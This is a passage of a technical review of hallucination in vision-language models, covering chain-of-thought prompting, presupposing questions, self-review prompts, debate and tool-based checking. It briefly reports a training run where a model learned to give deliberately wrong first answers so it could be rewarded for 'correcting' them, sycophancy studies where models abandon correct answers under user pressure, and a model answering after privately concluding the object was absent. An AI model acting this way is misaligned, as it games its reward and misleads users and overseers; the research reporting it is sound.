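| MiniCPM-V2-2B | 59.7 → 63.9 | 36.4 → 36.2 | 40.8 → 38.1 | 46.3 → 48.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 64.3 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 38.1 | 38.8 → 35.0 | 50.4 → 50.8 |
| Fuyu-8B | 50.3 → 47.2 | 39.8 → 34.2 | 23.9 → 23.7 | 23.7 → 23.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2 → 49.6 | 35.2 → 34.8 | 35.0 → 34.7 | 36.1 → 38.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52.7 → 54.4 | 36.4 → 36.3 | 43.6 → 44.1 | 37.6 → 40.9 |
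| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60.5 → 60.4 | 35.9 → 34.7 | 45.6 → 40.7 | 43.4 → 44.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.7 → 59.9 | 35.5 → 34.8 | 37.0 → 35.4 | 36.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 68.6 → 66.6 | 36.2 → 36.0 | 57.4 → 45.6 | 56.0 → 57.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.6 → 73.6 | 39.7 → 46.1 | 54.8 → 53.1 | 61.5 → 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.9 → 74.8 | 42.1 → 45.5 | 47.6 → 50.1 | 56.2 → 59.0 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting helps with short queries and completion but hurts most models on long text, especially the small ones. The table only partly supports this. On short texts, six of the ten models gained and four lost. (The paper lists LLaVA-1.6-34B's change as a gain of 1.97 points, but the scores it reports fell.) Nine gained on completion, but that prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so those gains don't measure the effect of chain-of-thought.

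On long texts, step-by-step prompts lowered the accuracy of eight models on yes/no questions and eight on multiple choice. If the errors under the two prompts are uncorrelated, a change has to exceed about 2.5 points to stand out from sampling error. On the yes/no questions, only Fuyu's loss and the gains of Qwen2-VL-72B and GPT-4o were that large. Four models clearly lost accuracy on multiple choice, and the largest loss by far, almost 12 points, was in a model with 34 billion parameters, so size is a poor guide to which models lose accuracy.

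### A floor under the long texts

The yes/no scores on long texts barely change because most models answer "yes" to nearly every text. With the standard prompt, Qwen-VL-Chat answered "yes" to all 1,372 image descriptions. GPT-4o answered "yes" to 58% of the short texts but 97% of the descriptions, although only 37% of the descriptions were true. Always answering "yes" would score an average of 34.1% on the long texts, while always answering "no" would score 65.9%, about 20 points more than the best model in the table.

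Long texts therefore cause problems even without a step-by-step instruction. With the standard prompt, six of the ten models were already within 2.5 points of the always-yes score, so they had almost no accuracy above that score to lose. Fuyu was the exception among the weak models, since it rejected about a fifth of the long texts with that prompt. With the modified prompt it scored 34.2%, almost exactly what it would get by accepting them all.

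The same arithmetic could explain Qwen2-VL-72B's gain. About two thirds of the long texts are false, so rejecting another 20% at random would raise accuracy by 6.4 points, the whole improvement. Qiu and colleagues report the share of "yes" answers for the standard prompt but not for the modified one, so it is unclear whether the model found more errors or just rejected more texts regardless of whether they were false.

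Formatting could explain LLaVA-1.6-34B's large loss on the multiple-choice questions. The model has to generate the letter of an option, and if it starts by analyzing the image, it may never give one. If about 21% of its answers had no readable letter and counted as wrong, that alone would lower its accuracy from 57.4% to 45.6%. Its other results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The model lost much less on the yes/no questions and gained on completion, which uses letters but doesn't ask for analysis.

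The paper also doesn't report whether the models wrote out any reasoning before they gave a letter. If they answered at once, the experiment compares a short instruction with a long one and doesn't test the effect of written reasoning.

### HALLUCINOGEN's questions

LongHalQA uses direct questions about whether a text is true. In most HALLUCINOGEN questions, the model has to notice on its own that the object it is asked about is missing. Seth and colleagues first released HALLUCINOGEN in December 2024, in *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models*, and presented it at a workshop in November 2025.

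It has 3,000 pairs of a photograph and an object, using photographs from MSCOCO, and 3,000 pairs of a chest X-ray and a disease. For each pair there are five wordings of each of three implicit question types. The paper compares these with direct "identification" questions like those in POPE. Here is one wording of each, applied to the laptop that isn't in the market photograph:

| Type | Question |
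|---|---|
| Identification | Is the laptop present in the image? |
| Localization | Describe where is laptop in the image. |
| Visual context | Describe the context and surroundings of laptop in the picture. |
| Counterfactual | What would happen if we removed the laptop from the image? |

The correct response to all four questions is that there is no laptop, but only the first is worded to allow that answer. The other three assume the laptop exists, so a model that simply does as it is told will invent one.

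Implicit questions were much harder for most models. Without step-by-step reasoning, mPLUG-Owl2 scored 88.2% on direct questions about everyday objects and 59.1% on implicit ones, while Qwen2-VL scored 87.3% and 69.1%. LLaVA-1.5, however, did better on localization (82.2%) than on direct questions (74.5%). The direct questions came from other benchmarks, so they may differ from the implicit ones in more than wording.

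Seth and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random noise, which leaves nothing to misperceive. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "no" to 69% of localization questions, 15% of visual-context questions and 10% of counterfactual ones. Misperception can't explain such a large gap between question types. The counterfactual figure is probably too low, because "The picture would look emptier" is a reasonable reply to a hypothetical question and doesn't clearly claim that the image contains a laptop.

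### Results with "Let's think step by step"

Seth and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, for which they cite the instruction "Let's think step by step", on what they call the four best-performing models. The table gives each model's accuracy on everyday objects, in percent, without and then with chain-of-thought.

| Question type | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2-Vision |
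|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 82.2 → 79.5 | 65.5 → 62.1 | 81.3 → 79.0 | 77.6 → 76.2 |
| Visual context | 59.5 → 57.1 | 57.3 → 54.4 | 70.4 → 67.6 | 64.6 → 63.0 |
| Counterfactual | 47.3 → 47.1 | 51.4 → 50.4 | 51.2 → 50.8 | 55.6 → 54.3 |

All twelve scores fell, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. About half of the localization and visual-context losses exceed a cautious estimate of sampling error. The counterfactual losses don't, and those scores were already close to chance. The X-ray scores also all fell, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, but they started between 48% and 55%, close to chance, so they had little room to fall.

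Some of the lost accuracy may come from adding any sentence to the prompt. In a separate test, Seth and colleagues told the models to respond "no" if the object was absent. Ten of the twelve scores fell, mostly by about a point, even though the instruction should have helped. Two of the counterfactual scores from that test, 50.80 for Qwen2-VL and 54.32 for Llama, match the step-by-step scores to two decimal places, so one set may contain copying errors.

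The paper attributes the losses to mistakes that build up over longer responses. In its example, LLaVA-1.5 answers a direct question about a chair. The model correctly says there is none when it answers without reasoning, but with reasoning it lists four laptops, a backpack and a chair, and places the chair beside the backpack. So a model can invent an object while reasoning even when the question didn't presuppose that object. The paper reports no step-by-step scores for direct questions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

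### Stray negatives

Scoring is a bigger worry, because software turned each free-text answer into "yes" or "no" by looking for negative words such as "no", "not" and "never". If a model said that the cat in the market photograph was "not on the stall but under it", the software would record that the model denied the cat's existence. Longer answers are more likely to contain such words, so this scoring could penalise reasoning even if the model's judgment stayed the same.

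Even a small effect can matter. A hypothetical detector that accepts 90% of present objects and 30% of absent ones has an accuracy of 80% on balanced data. If stray negatives caused 9% of its "yes" answers to be counted as "no", its acceptance rates would appear to be 82% and 27%, and its accuracy would drop to 77.3%. This 2.7-point drop is as big as LLaVA-1.5's loss on localization.

Seth and colleagues also classified the answers with GPT-4o, and they report that the results agreed closely with those from the keyword method. But they print GPT-4o results only for the main comparison of models, which did not use the step-by-step instruction. They treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, although wrongly denying that an object is in the image also lowers accuracy.

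### "Where is the dog?"

The market photograph has a grey cat asleep under the stall and no dog. Suppose someone asks a VLM "Where is the dog?" and tells it to think step by step. It might write this (the example is invented):

> The question asks for the position of the dog. There is a small animal lying under the stall. It has grey fur and its eyes are closed, so the dog is asleep. The stall is directly above it. The dog is under the market stall.

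Nearly everything here is correct, including the fur, the closed eyes and the position. The mistake is in the first sentence, which sets the task as finding the dog, with no step to check whether there is one. The model then picks the cat as the best match and labels it "the dog" in the third sentence. After that, the model would have to contradict its own description to conclude that there is no dog.

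The question "Is there a dog?" would instead call for comparing the animal's ears and muzzle with a dog's, and "no" would be an ordinary answer.

### The same object, asked about in two ways

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this on models from 2025 and 2026. They took 258 MSCOCO photographs and paired an object in each with an absent lookalike, such as a magazine where the picture has a newspaper. They asked about the lookalike both directly and in a question that assumed it was there. Another absent object, chosen without regard to resemblance, served as a control.

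They ran five models with reasoning off and on. The models were trained to do this reasoning, so it differs from a step-by-step prompt. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? (present) | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the magazine in the image? (absent lookalike) | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? (absent, no resemblance) | 84.7 | 74.4 |
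| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? (absent lookalike) | 60.9 | 40.2 |

Reasoning barely changed accuracy on the direct questions. On presupposing questions about lookalikes, it lowered the accuracy of all five models by 14 to 38 points, with the largest drop for Qwen3.5-Plus (74.8% to 36.8%). The second and fourth rows use the same images and objects, so the drop must come from the wording of the question. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors in the fourth row, the same model had correctly rejected the object in the same photograph when asked directly.

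In a more blatant example than the invented dog, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its printed reasoning, the model concluded that there was no licence plate. It then wrote, "But I have to answer the question", considered which nearby sign the user might have meant, and answered "right" without mentioning that the plate was missing.

For the two Qwen3-VL models, "reasoning on" means a separately trained version, so differences in training could also affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues also never ask where an object is when it is present, so the last two rows don't show whether reasoning changed the models' ability to tell present objects from absent ones or only their threshold for treating an object as present. A second model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human on 92% of the sampled answers to the hardest questions,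 which is high enough to support a 20-point difference.

### Is the missing object visible to the model?

Internal measurements suggest that these models often encode the object's absence. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, used photographs in which software had erased an object, and asked about the erased object's colour, number, location or state. The 2025 model Qwen3-VL-30B handled only 37% of these questions correctly. Yet a simple classifier, using the model's internal signals from before the model answered, could tell erased objects from present ones with an AUROC of 99.9%. The classifier may have picked up traces of the editing, since its AUROC fell to 81% on a second dataset. Even so, the model's internal signals contain more information about the object than its answers show.

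Guo and colleagues then told the model to check first whether the object was there. Accuracy rose from 37% to 83% on erased objects but fell from 96% to 89% on present ones. If these are treated as correct rejections and correct acceptances, d′ rises from roughly 1.5 to 2.2 and c from −1.1 to −0.1. So the instruction made the model much stricter about accepting that an object was present, and probably better at telling the two cases apart. A general request to inspect the image carefully helped less.

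The habit may come from training. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) points out that a question about a bicycle's colour assumes there is a bicycle, and that a model trained only on questions about objects that are in the image learns to treat the object as present. In the paper, versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained on such questions made up details of absent objects, whereas a version trained to write descriptions rejected the questions. The evidence is a handful of printed examples, which illustrate the idea more than they test it.

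A detector should first ask whether the object exists, and ask about its position or colour only if the answer is yes. With this check, the model wrongly denies some objects that are present. Guo and colleagues reduced these errors by adding the check only when their classifier predicted that the object was missing, which kept accuracy at 95.5% on present objects and 82.5% on erased ones. This method requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model usually don't have.

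## Asking a model to review its own answer

A self-reflective prompt comes after the model's answer, unlike Guo and colleagues' check for a missing object, which comes before it. In tests on VLMs, general requests to review an answer mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it slightly. Gains came mainly from short questions about single details, special training, or a second model that chose which answer to keep.

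### Repaired and spoiled answers

A review can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let a be the accuracy before the review, R the share of wrong answers it repairs and H the share of right answers it spoils. In Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, the change in accuracy is

change = (1 − a) × R − a × H.

Suppose a detector judges 80 of 100 statements correctly, and a review then corrects 10% of the 20 errors, or 2 verdicts. If the review also makes 3% of the 80 correct verdicts wrong, it loses 2.4, and accuracy falls to 79.6%. Accuracy falls even though the review is over three times as likely to correct an error as to introduce one, because there are four times as many correct verdicts as errors.

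With the same two rates, the result depends on where the detector starts:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | R/H needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53.5% | 1 |
| 70% | 70.9% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 79.6% | 4 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 9 |

When a model reviews its own yes/no verdicts, it only has to choose which ones to change, because changing a wrong verdict always makes it right. The review improves accuracy if more than half of the changed verdicts were wrong.

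A review can also have the same effect as changing a threshold. If a review raised the market detector's threshold from 35 to 60, it would correct the verdict on the black cat but make the one on the brass scale wrong, so accuracy would stay at 75%.

Zhang's experiments are text-only and cover 29 open-weight language models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B first answered 89% correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and changed only 5% of the right ones to wrong. Accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because there were many more right answers than wrong ones, so the review corrected 122 answers and spoiled 159. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 BoolQ tests.

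The wording of the review instruction also mattered. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it the least, while more forceful instructions to switch answers added more newly wrong answers than newly corrected ones.

### Noticing a mistake partway through

In *Sherlock*, Ding and Zhang (2025) planted mistakes in the reasoning of two VLMs: LLaVA-CoT, which learned to reason from written examples, and VL-Rethinker, which learned by reinforcement learning, where good answers are rewarded. A language model rewrote one important step in the first half of each VLM's reasoning to make it wrong. The VLM then continued from that step, with the image still available.

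Ding and Zhang gave the rewriting model an example in which the false step misreports the lengths marked on two sides of a triangle. Comparing the step with the figure would expose this hallucination.

Accuracy fell to about 25%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Ding and Zhang also counted how often the VLM went on to write "wait", "however" or "check", which they took as signs of reflection. On 1,000 visual mathematics problems from MathVista:

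| Model | Continuations with such a word | Correct final answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 104 | 27.9% |
| VL-Rethinker | 94 | 63.8% |

The two models seem to have failed differently. When LLaVA-CoT wrote one of these words, it did little better than its overall 25%. VL-Rethinker did much better when it wrote one, either because it had detected the mistake or because those problems were easier, but it wrote one in fewer than 10% of cases.

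The word count is a crude measure because "however" is common in ordinary reasoning and a model can correct itself without using any of the three words. With about 100 cases per model, each percentage is also uncertain by nearly 10 points either way.

### A general request for a better answer

Ding and Zhang also tested having a model review its finished response. They show the model its response, labelled as an "example response", and ask for a clearer and more accurate one. The model can refine the example or write a new response, and it does this for three rounds.

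The table shows scores before and after review, both on HallusionBench, a hallucination test with 346 images and 1,129 questions, and averaged over eight benchmarks. Ding and Zhang trained their model, Sherlock, to rewrite the faulty part of a response.

| Model | HallusionBench | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 47.7 → 46.4 | 63.2 → 63.0 |
| Mulberry | 47.8 → 46.6 | 63.9 → 63.8 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 45.6 → 39.4 | 63.4 → 48.2 |
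| Sherlock, first version | 45.5 → 47.5 | 62.2 → 63.0 |
| Sherlock, final version | 48.7 → 51.2 | 64.1 → 65.4 |

On HallusionBench, a change of less than about 3 points could be sampling error, and every change in the table except LlamaV-o1's is that small. LlamaV-o1 was trained to reason over several turns of conversation, and the review prompt came after the last turn, in a format it had not seen. Its score probably collapsed mainly because of this unfamiliar format rather than poor judgment. The small InternVL2 models may have had a similar problem on CCHall.

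All four versions of Sherlock gained 0.8 to 1.3 points on average, so training probably helped. But much of the benefit may come from having more attempts. When Ding and Zhang took the most common of eight fresh answers from the final version, the average rose to 65.1, almost as high as with three rounds of review, although review took only half the computing time.

One of their printed examples also looks more like repeated attempts than checking. The question is what the object in a photograph is for. Sherlock first described a fish cooking in water and chose "cooking". In the first review it described the fish as cooking in oil and chose "fry", the right answer. The second review went back to water and the third to oil, but both kept the answer "fry", so at least one right answer came with a false description of the photograph.

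### Adding "Wait"

A shorter intervention is to add a word such as "Wait" after a model's answer so that it keeps reasoning. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model, and recorded changes in both directions as shares of all answers:

| Added word | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
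|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 79.8% | 79.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| "Alternatively" | 79.8% | 79.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

"Wait" corrected about 1.5% of the wrong answers and made about 0.25% of the right answers wrong. That ratio is good enough to break even, but the model almost never changed its answer.

Ding and colleagues attribute this to training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, and few training responses go from wrong to right. Such cases stayed below 1% even with a prompt that encouraged correction.

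Directly rewarding corrections caused a different problem. In one run, a wrong answer followed by a right one received a reward of 1, while two right answers received 0.75. After about 200 training steps, the model began writing a wrong first answer despite correct reasoning, then "correcting" it. A large improvement between a model's first and second answers is therefore weak evidence of good reviewing unless the first answers are as good as before.

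They solved this by recombining attempts at the same problem. Eight responses, each with a first and a second attempt, give 64 possible pairs, many of which can go from wrong to right. At the start of training, the model learned only from the second attempts, so it was not rewarded for making the first ones worse. The finished model scored an average of 1.0 point higher than the best comparison method across seven benchmarks, but that gain reflects better first answers as well as better corrections.

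### Emotional wording and a second model

*ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether emotional wording helps VLMs correct themselves. A separate verifier, Google's Gemma3-12B, judges the first answer. If the verifier rejects it, the VLM receives the image and question again with a sentence such as "I'm feeling really sad and disappointed right now." The verifier then chooses between the two answers. In the published procedure, the VLM doesn't receive its first answer, so this is closer to a second attempt than to a review.

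ESC raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on all three versions of POPE. The accuracy and F1 scores together also reveal how many present and absent objects the model accepted:

| POPE version | Accuracy | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.9% → 89.6% | 78.5% → 82.1% | 2.7% → 3.0% |
| Popular | 86.1% → 87.4% | 78.6% → 82.3% | 6.4% → 7.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% → 84.5% | 78.3% → 82.1% | 11.4% → 13.1% |

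LLaVA was more accurate with ESC because it missed fewer of the objects that were present. It also accepted slightly more absent objects, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as less hallucination. About half of the accuracy gain comes from a more lenient threshold, and d′ rose by less than 0.1 on each version.

Across all 9,000 questions, the verifier rejected 1,263 of LLaVA's answers and chose the new answer in 445 cases. The net gain was about 122 correct answers. If every replacement changed the verdict, ESC corrected about 283 wrong answers and replaced about 162 correct ones with wrong ones.

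ESC raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the adversarial version from 50.8% to 80.4%, but the starting score was abnormal. The starting F1 of 3.4 means the model accepted only about 2% of the objects that were present. Qwen2-VL scored 87.3% on direct object questions in Seth and colleagues' tests, so a working direct prompt would probably have done better than ESC. Even with ESC, the model missed more than a third of the objects. On HallusionBench, ESC raised answer accuracy by only 1.1 points for LLaVA and 0.6 for Qwen2-VL.

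Nguyen and colleagues compared ESC with plain prompts only on VLSafe, a test of whether a model answers harmful requests. Here are the shares that LLaVA answered, where lower is better:

| Condition | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.6% |
| Verifier without added feedback | 69.1% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 70.1% |
| "This is very important to my career." | 54.4% |
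| "Please review your answer carefully and revise it if needed." | 48.6% |
| Emotional sentence | 31.2% |

The plain review prompt achieved more than half of the emotional prompt's improvement. The test may also favour emotional wording because it counts irrelevant replies as safe, so a model that responded to the user's sadness instead of the request would pass. Without a plain-prompt comparison on POPE or HallusionBench, it is unclear whether emotional wording helps with hallucinations.

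### Short questions about a long description

*Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) splits a description into single facts and asks the same model a yes/no question about each one, instead of asking it to review the whole description. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a living room as having a potted plant and a dining table, but when asked about each object separately, it correctly answered that neither was there.

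Direct prompting can be used to review an answer. For the market caption, the questions would include "Is there a laptop on the stall?" and "Is the cat black?" Like the questions in POPE, each requires only a short verdict on one detail. In a long description, the earlier words can make the next object seem likely, and asking about that object separately removes much of their influence.

Han and colleagues checked 100 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's verdicts by hand. The table gives the share that were right:

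| Type of fact | "No" was right | "Yes" was right |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 94% | 97% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |

With 100 questions spread over six cells, most of these figures probably have a margin of error of more than 10 points. It is still plausible that the method works well for objects and less well for relations and attributes.

The figures don't directly give the share of hallucinations that the questions catch. Suppose the model answered "no" to 30 of 100 statements about relations and "yes" to the other 70. At the rates in the table, it would catch about 23 hallucinations, miss about 18 and wrongly reject about 7 true statements. With the same split for objects, it would catch about 28 hallucinations and miss about 2.

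The method depends on contradictions between a model's descriptions and its verdicts. Li and colleagues found almost no such contradictions in the captions of two models from 2023. Han and colleagues use long descriptions, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since LLaVA hallucinated more when it wrote more. The method should also work less well when a model repeats its mistake in the verdict, as Llama-4 may have done with its own captions in HalDec-Bench.

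Han and colleagues used the contradictions mainly to train the model to prefer descriptions with fewer of them. LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER's descriptions fell from 36.4% to 10.3%. Its F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 74.7% to 85.2%, which suggests that the model didn't improve just by describing less.

*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) uses targeted questions without training. The system looks for signs of uncertainty in a response, such as hedging words and attention spread thinly over the image. It then enlarges parts of the image that received little attention and asks about the doubtful claim, for example whether an object is visible in that region. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate fell by 9.8 percentage points, and accuracy on adversarial POPE rose by 4.7 points.

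The enlarged regions may matter more than the extra question, since they can reveal details the model missed in the full image. The system also deletes contradicted claims and hedges ambiguous ones, which could reduce the hallucination rate without improving the model's perception. Sanogo and Ardiccioni tested only one model, so the result needs repeating.

### "Are you sure?"

Some review prompts tell the model that it is wrong. *Flattery in Motion* (2025) tests video models by repeating the model's answer and adding "I don't think this answer is correct. Are you sure about it?" The model must then reply with a single letter and no explanation. If it changes its answer, it may be deferring to the user rather than re-examining the video.

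Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, and it reverses a random 20% of its verdicts when a user objects to all of them. Out of 100 verdicts, it corrects 4 of the 20 errors but gets 16 of the 80 correct verdicts wrong, so accuracy falls to 68%.

Such losses do occur in VLMs. According to *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), the 2024 benchmark MM-SY showed that models gave up correct answers under pressure while ignoring the visual evidence. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) counts how often models' moral judgments about images change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. On its Moralise dataset, changes from right to wrong were more common, and the net loss of correct answers was statistically significant for every model except Qwen-VL-Max.

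Larger models don't always resist the pressure better. On Moralise, Qwen3-VL-2B gave in 27.0% of the time and the 32B version 10.9%. On MM-MoralBench, the 32B version gave in slightly more often than the 2B version, at 19.5% against 15.8%.

An objection can also suggest a different answer, so *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) uses separate prompts for "I think you are wrong are you sure?" and for the same objection with a suggested answer added. This distinction disappears for a true/false verdict, because telling a detector that "true" is wrong also tells it which answer the user wants. A neutral instruction to keep or change the verdict reveals less about the answer the user wants, though a model might still take any request for review as a hint that it made a mistake.

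### Can a model find its own errors?

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) argues that a review without outside information is just another attempt at the question. The model produced its first answer from the question alone, so that answer adds no information about the truth.

In text-only tests on multiple-choice mathematics problems, reviewing their own answers changed five language models' accuracy by between −1.8% and +0.6% of its starting value, whereas people who did the same task improved by 6.0%. Reviewing their answers made all five models worse at predicting the rating that went with a film review.

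Reviewing an answer can improve it even though the first answer adds no new information, because VLMs don't extract everything useful from the question and the image the first time. Guo and colleagues found signals of a missing object inside a model that still answered as if the object were there, and LLaVA-1.5 rejected objects that it had just described. A narrower question or an enlarged image region can bring out information that was already available. Sherlock's small gains suggest that training can also improve how a model uses its second attempt.

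Self-checking still appears to be a weak way of choosing between answers. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' VLSafe comparisons, LLaVA answered 50.3% of harmful requests when it acted as its own verifier and 40.1% when Gemma3-12B was the verifier. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether VLMs benefit from verifying their own answers, as language models often do in mathematics. They found that both self-verification and majority voting improved performance, but voting improved it significantly more.

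A fair test of a review prompt would therefore compare it with asking the original question several more times and taking the most common verdict. Most of the VLM experiments compare review only with a single first answer. The gains from the self-reflective prompt SRO on CCHall also lack this control.

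## Adding a description, a debate or outside tools

A model that reviews its own answer usually has only the image and its earlier text. Three methods from 2024 also give it a description of the image, objections from a second copy of the model, or the output of tools such as an object detector. On CCHall, debate and tools outperformed a plain reason-first prompt for the stronger models, but the description did not clearly outperform it for any model that could do the task. All three methods use more model calls than the prompts they are compared with.

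### Describing the image first

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) argue in *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs* that VLMs can recognise what is in an image and often know the relevant facts, but fail to connect the two. To test this, they had GPT-4 rewrite visual questions so that a model could answer them without the image. The models did better on the rewritten questions than on the originals, a difference the team calls the "visual perception gap".

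This may overstate the models' visual ability. GPT-4 had to pick out the relevant visual details and put them into words, which is a large part of the task. The team also found that models hallucinate more when describing charts and mathematical figures than when describing ordinary photographs.

Their method, VDGD (Visual Description Grounded Decoding), has four steps:

1. The model describes the image in detail.
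2. The description goes in front of the question.
3. As the model writes its answer, the method discards any candidate for the next word that is much less probable than the leading one.
4. It re-ranks the remaining candidates by how well they fit the description and the question.

The fourth step uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single candidate word w, the formula simplifies. At each position j in the description and question, the model assigns some probability pⱼ(w) to w as the next word. The divergence there is −log pⱼ(w), and VDGD takes the smallest value over all positions. The new probability of w is therefore proportional to

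maxⱼ pⱼ(w),

the highest probability that w had anywhere in that text. The word's original probability matters only for the cut-off in step 3.

Suppose a model describing the market photograph gives "three" melons a probability of 40% and "two" 35%. Its earlier description includes "two green melons", where "two" had a probability of 80% and "three" 10%. If neither word had a higher probability elsewhere in the description, VDGD gives "two" a probability of 0.8/0.9, or 89%. But if the description had wrongly mentioned three melons, VDGD would have reinforced the mistake. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the description accumulate.

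Re-ranking is reasonable because models often hallucinate a word when other words were also plausible. In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of AMBER photographs, an average of about four candidate words were plausible where the model hallucinated, compared with one elsewhere.

VDGD should help a detector less. A verdict such as "True" or an option letter doesn't describe anything in the image, so its probability in the description is weak evidence of whether it is right. Any benefit would have to come from the reasoning before the verdict. VDGD also needs the model's probabilities at every position, which GPT-4o and Gemini don't fully expose to outside users. Zhang and colleagues report VDGD scores for both models on CCHall without explaining how they got around this limit, so they may have tested only the added description.

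The original tests used reasoning benchmarks, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The largest gain was 33%, on MathVista's visual mathematics problems, where LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 1.65 to 2.19, which is still poor.

### Two debaters and a judge

HalluciMAD, the debate method by Lin and colleagues, is meant for models that settle on a first impression. Three copies of a model take part. For the question "Is there a laptop in the image?", the debate goes like this:

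1. Debaters A and B answer separately. The prompts tell A to be conservative and B to be imaginative.
2. If A answers "yes", it must give the laptop's colour, shape and size, its rough position and the objects near it.
3. B receives a summary of A's answer and responds.
4. A receives B's full response and reconsiders.
5. If they still disagree, a judge reads both sides and decides.

In step 3, B receives the object's attributes but not its position, because B agreed with A too readily when it received all of A's details. In one photograph, A mistook a Stormtrooper's handbag for a television. B agreed when it received all of A's details, including false ones about position, but kept identifying the object as a handbag when it received only colour and shape.

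Lin and colleagues tested the method on POPE. Their figures for the adversarial version also reveal how many present and absent objects each model accepted:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 83.0% | 78.9% | 12.9% |
| | Self-reflection only | 84.1% | 76.7% | 8.5% |
| | Debate | 85.9% | 73.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | Direct | 82.2% | 74.9% | 10.6% |
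| | Self-reflection only | 82.9% | 79.7% | 13.9% |
| | Debate | 84.4% | 81.4% | 12.5% |

Debate made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient. GPT-4o almost stopped accepting absent objects. It also became better at telling present objects from absent ones, with d′ rising from about 1.9 to 2.7. Gemini's d′ rose only from 1.9 to 2.0. Most of Gemini's gain came from accepting more objects, both present and absent, which is odd for a method meant to reduce hallucination.

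The imaginative debater may be partly responsible. Lin and colleagues also tested objects that are out of view but easy to infer, such as a television in front of someone holding a games controller. With debate, Gemini accepted 69% of them, up from 46%. They count this as creativity, but for a detector it is a mistake. (The percentages fit a test of only 13 questions.)

### Splitting text into claims and checking them with tools

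A debate between copies of one model can't supply information that the model lacks. UniHD, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, brings in outside evidence. Applied to the market caption, it would work as follows:

1. **Claims.** A VLM splits the caption into statements such as "There are three melons", "There is a laptop" and "The cat is black".
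2. **Questions.** The VLM writes a query for each tool that a claim calls for, or "none".
3. **Tools.** An object detector, Grounding DINO, looks for melons and laptops and returns the position of each one it finds. Another program reads any text in the image, and a web search checks facts. For attributes, the VLM itself answers a question such as "What color is the cat?"
4. **Verdict.** The VLM receives the image, the claims and the evidence, and labels each claim with a reason.

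The object detector should find two melons and no laptop. The cat's colour is not checked independently, because the same VLM answers the question and judges the claim. Step 4, the last step, is an answer-first prompt because its required format puts each verdict before its reason.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, MHaluBench, with 200 captions, 200 answers to questions about images and 220 generated images. Three annotators labelled each claim. The team compared UniHD with "self-check" prompts, which ask the same model to reason about the claims without tools. The zero-shot version includes no worked examples and the two-shot version includes two. These are the macro-F1 scores for individual claims:

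| Method | Gemini Pro Vision, text | Gemini Pro Vision, images | GPT-4V, text | GPT-4V, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check, zero-shot | 62.3 | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Self-check, two-shot | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| UniHD | 77.4 | 75.4 | 81.6 | 85.8 |

Two worked examples raised every score by more than adding the tools did afterwards, although the two gains were nearly equal for GPT-4V on images. UniHD's prompts also include examples, so the two-shot row is the fairer baseline. On text, the tools added 2.7 points for Gemini and 2.6 for GPT-4V. GPT-4V improved mostly because it got better at telling hallucinated claims from true ones. It caught 85.3% of the hallucinated claims, up from 80.0%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by less than a point.

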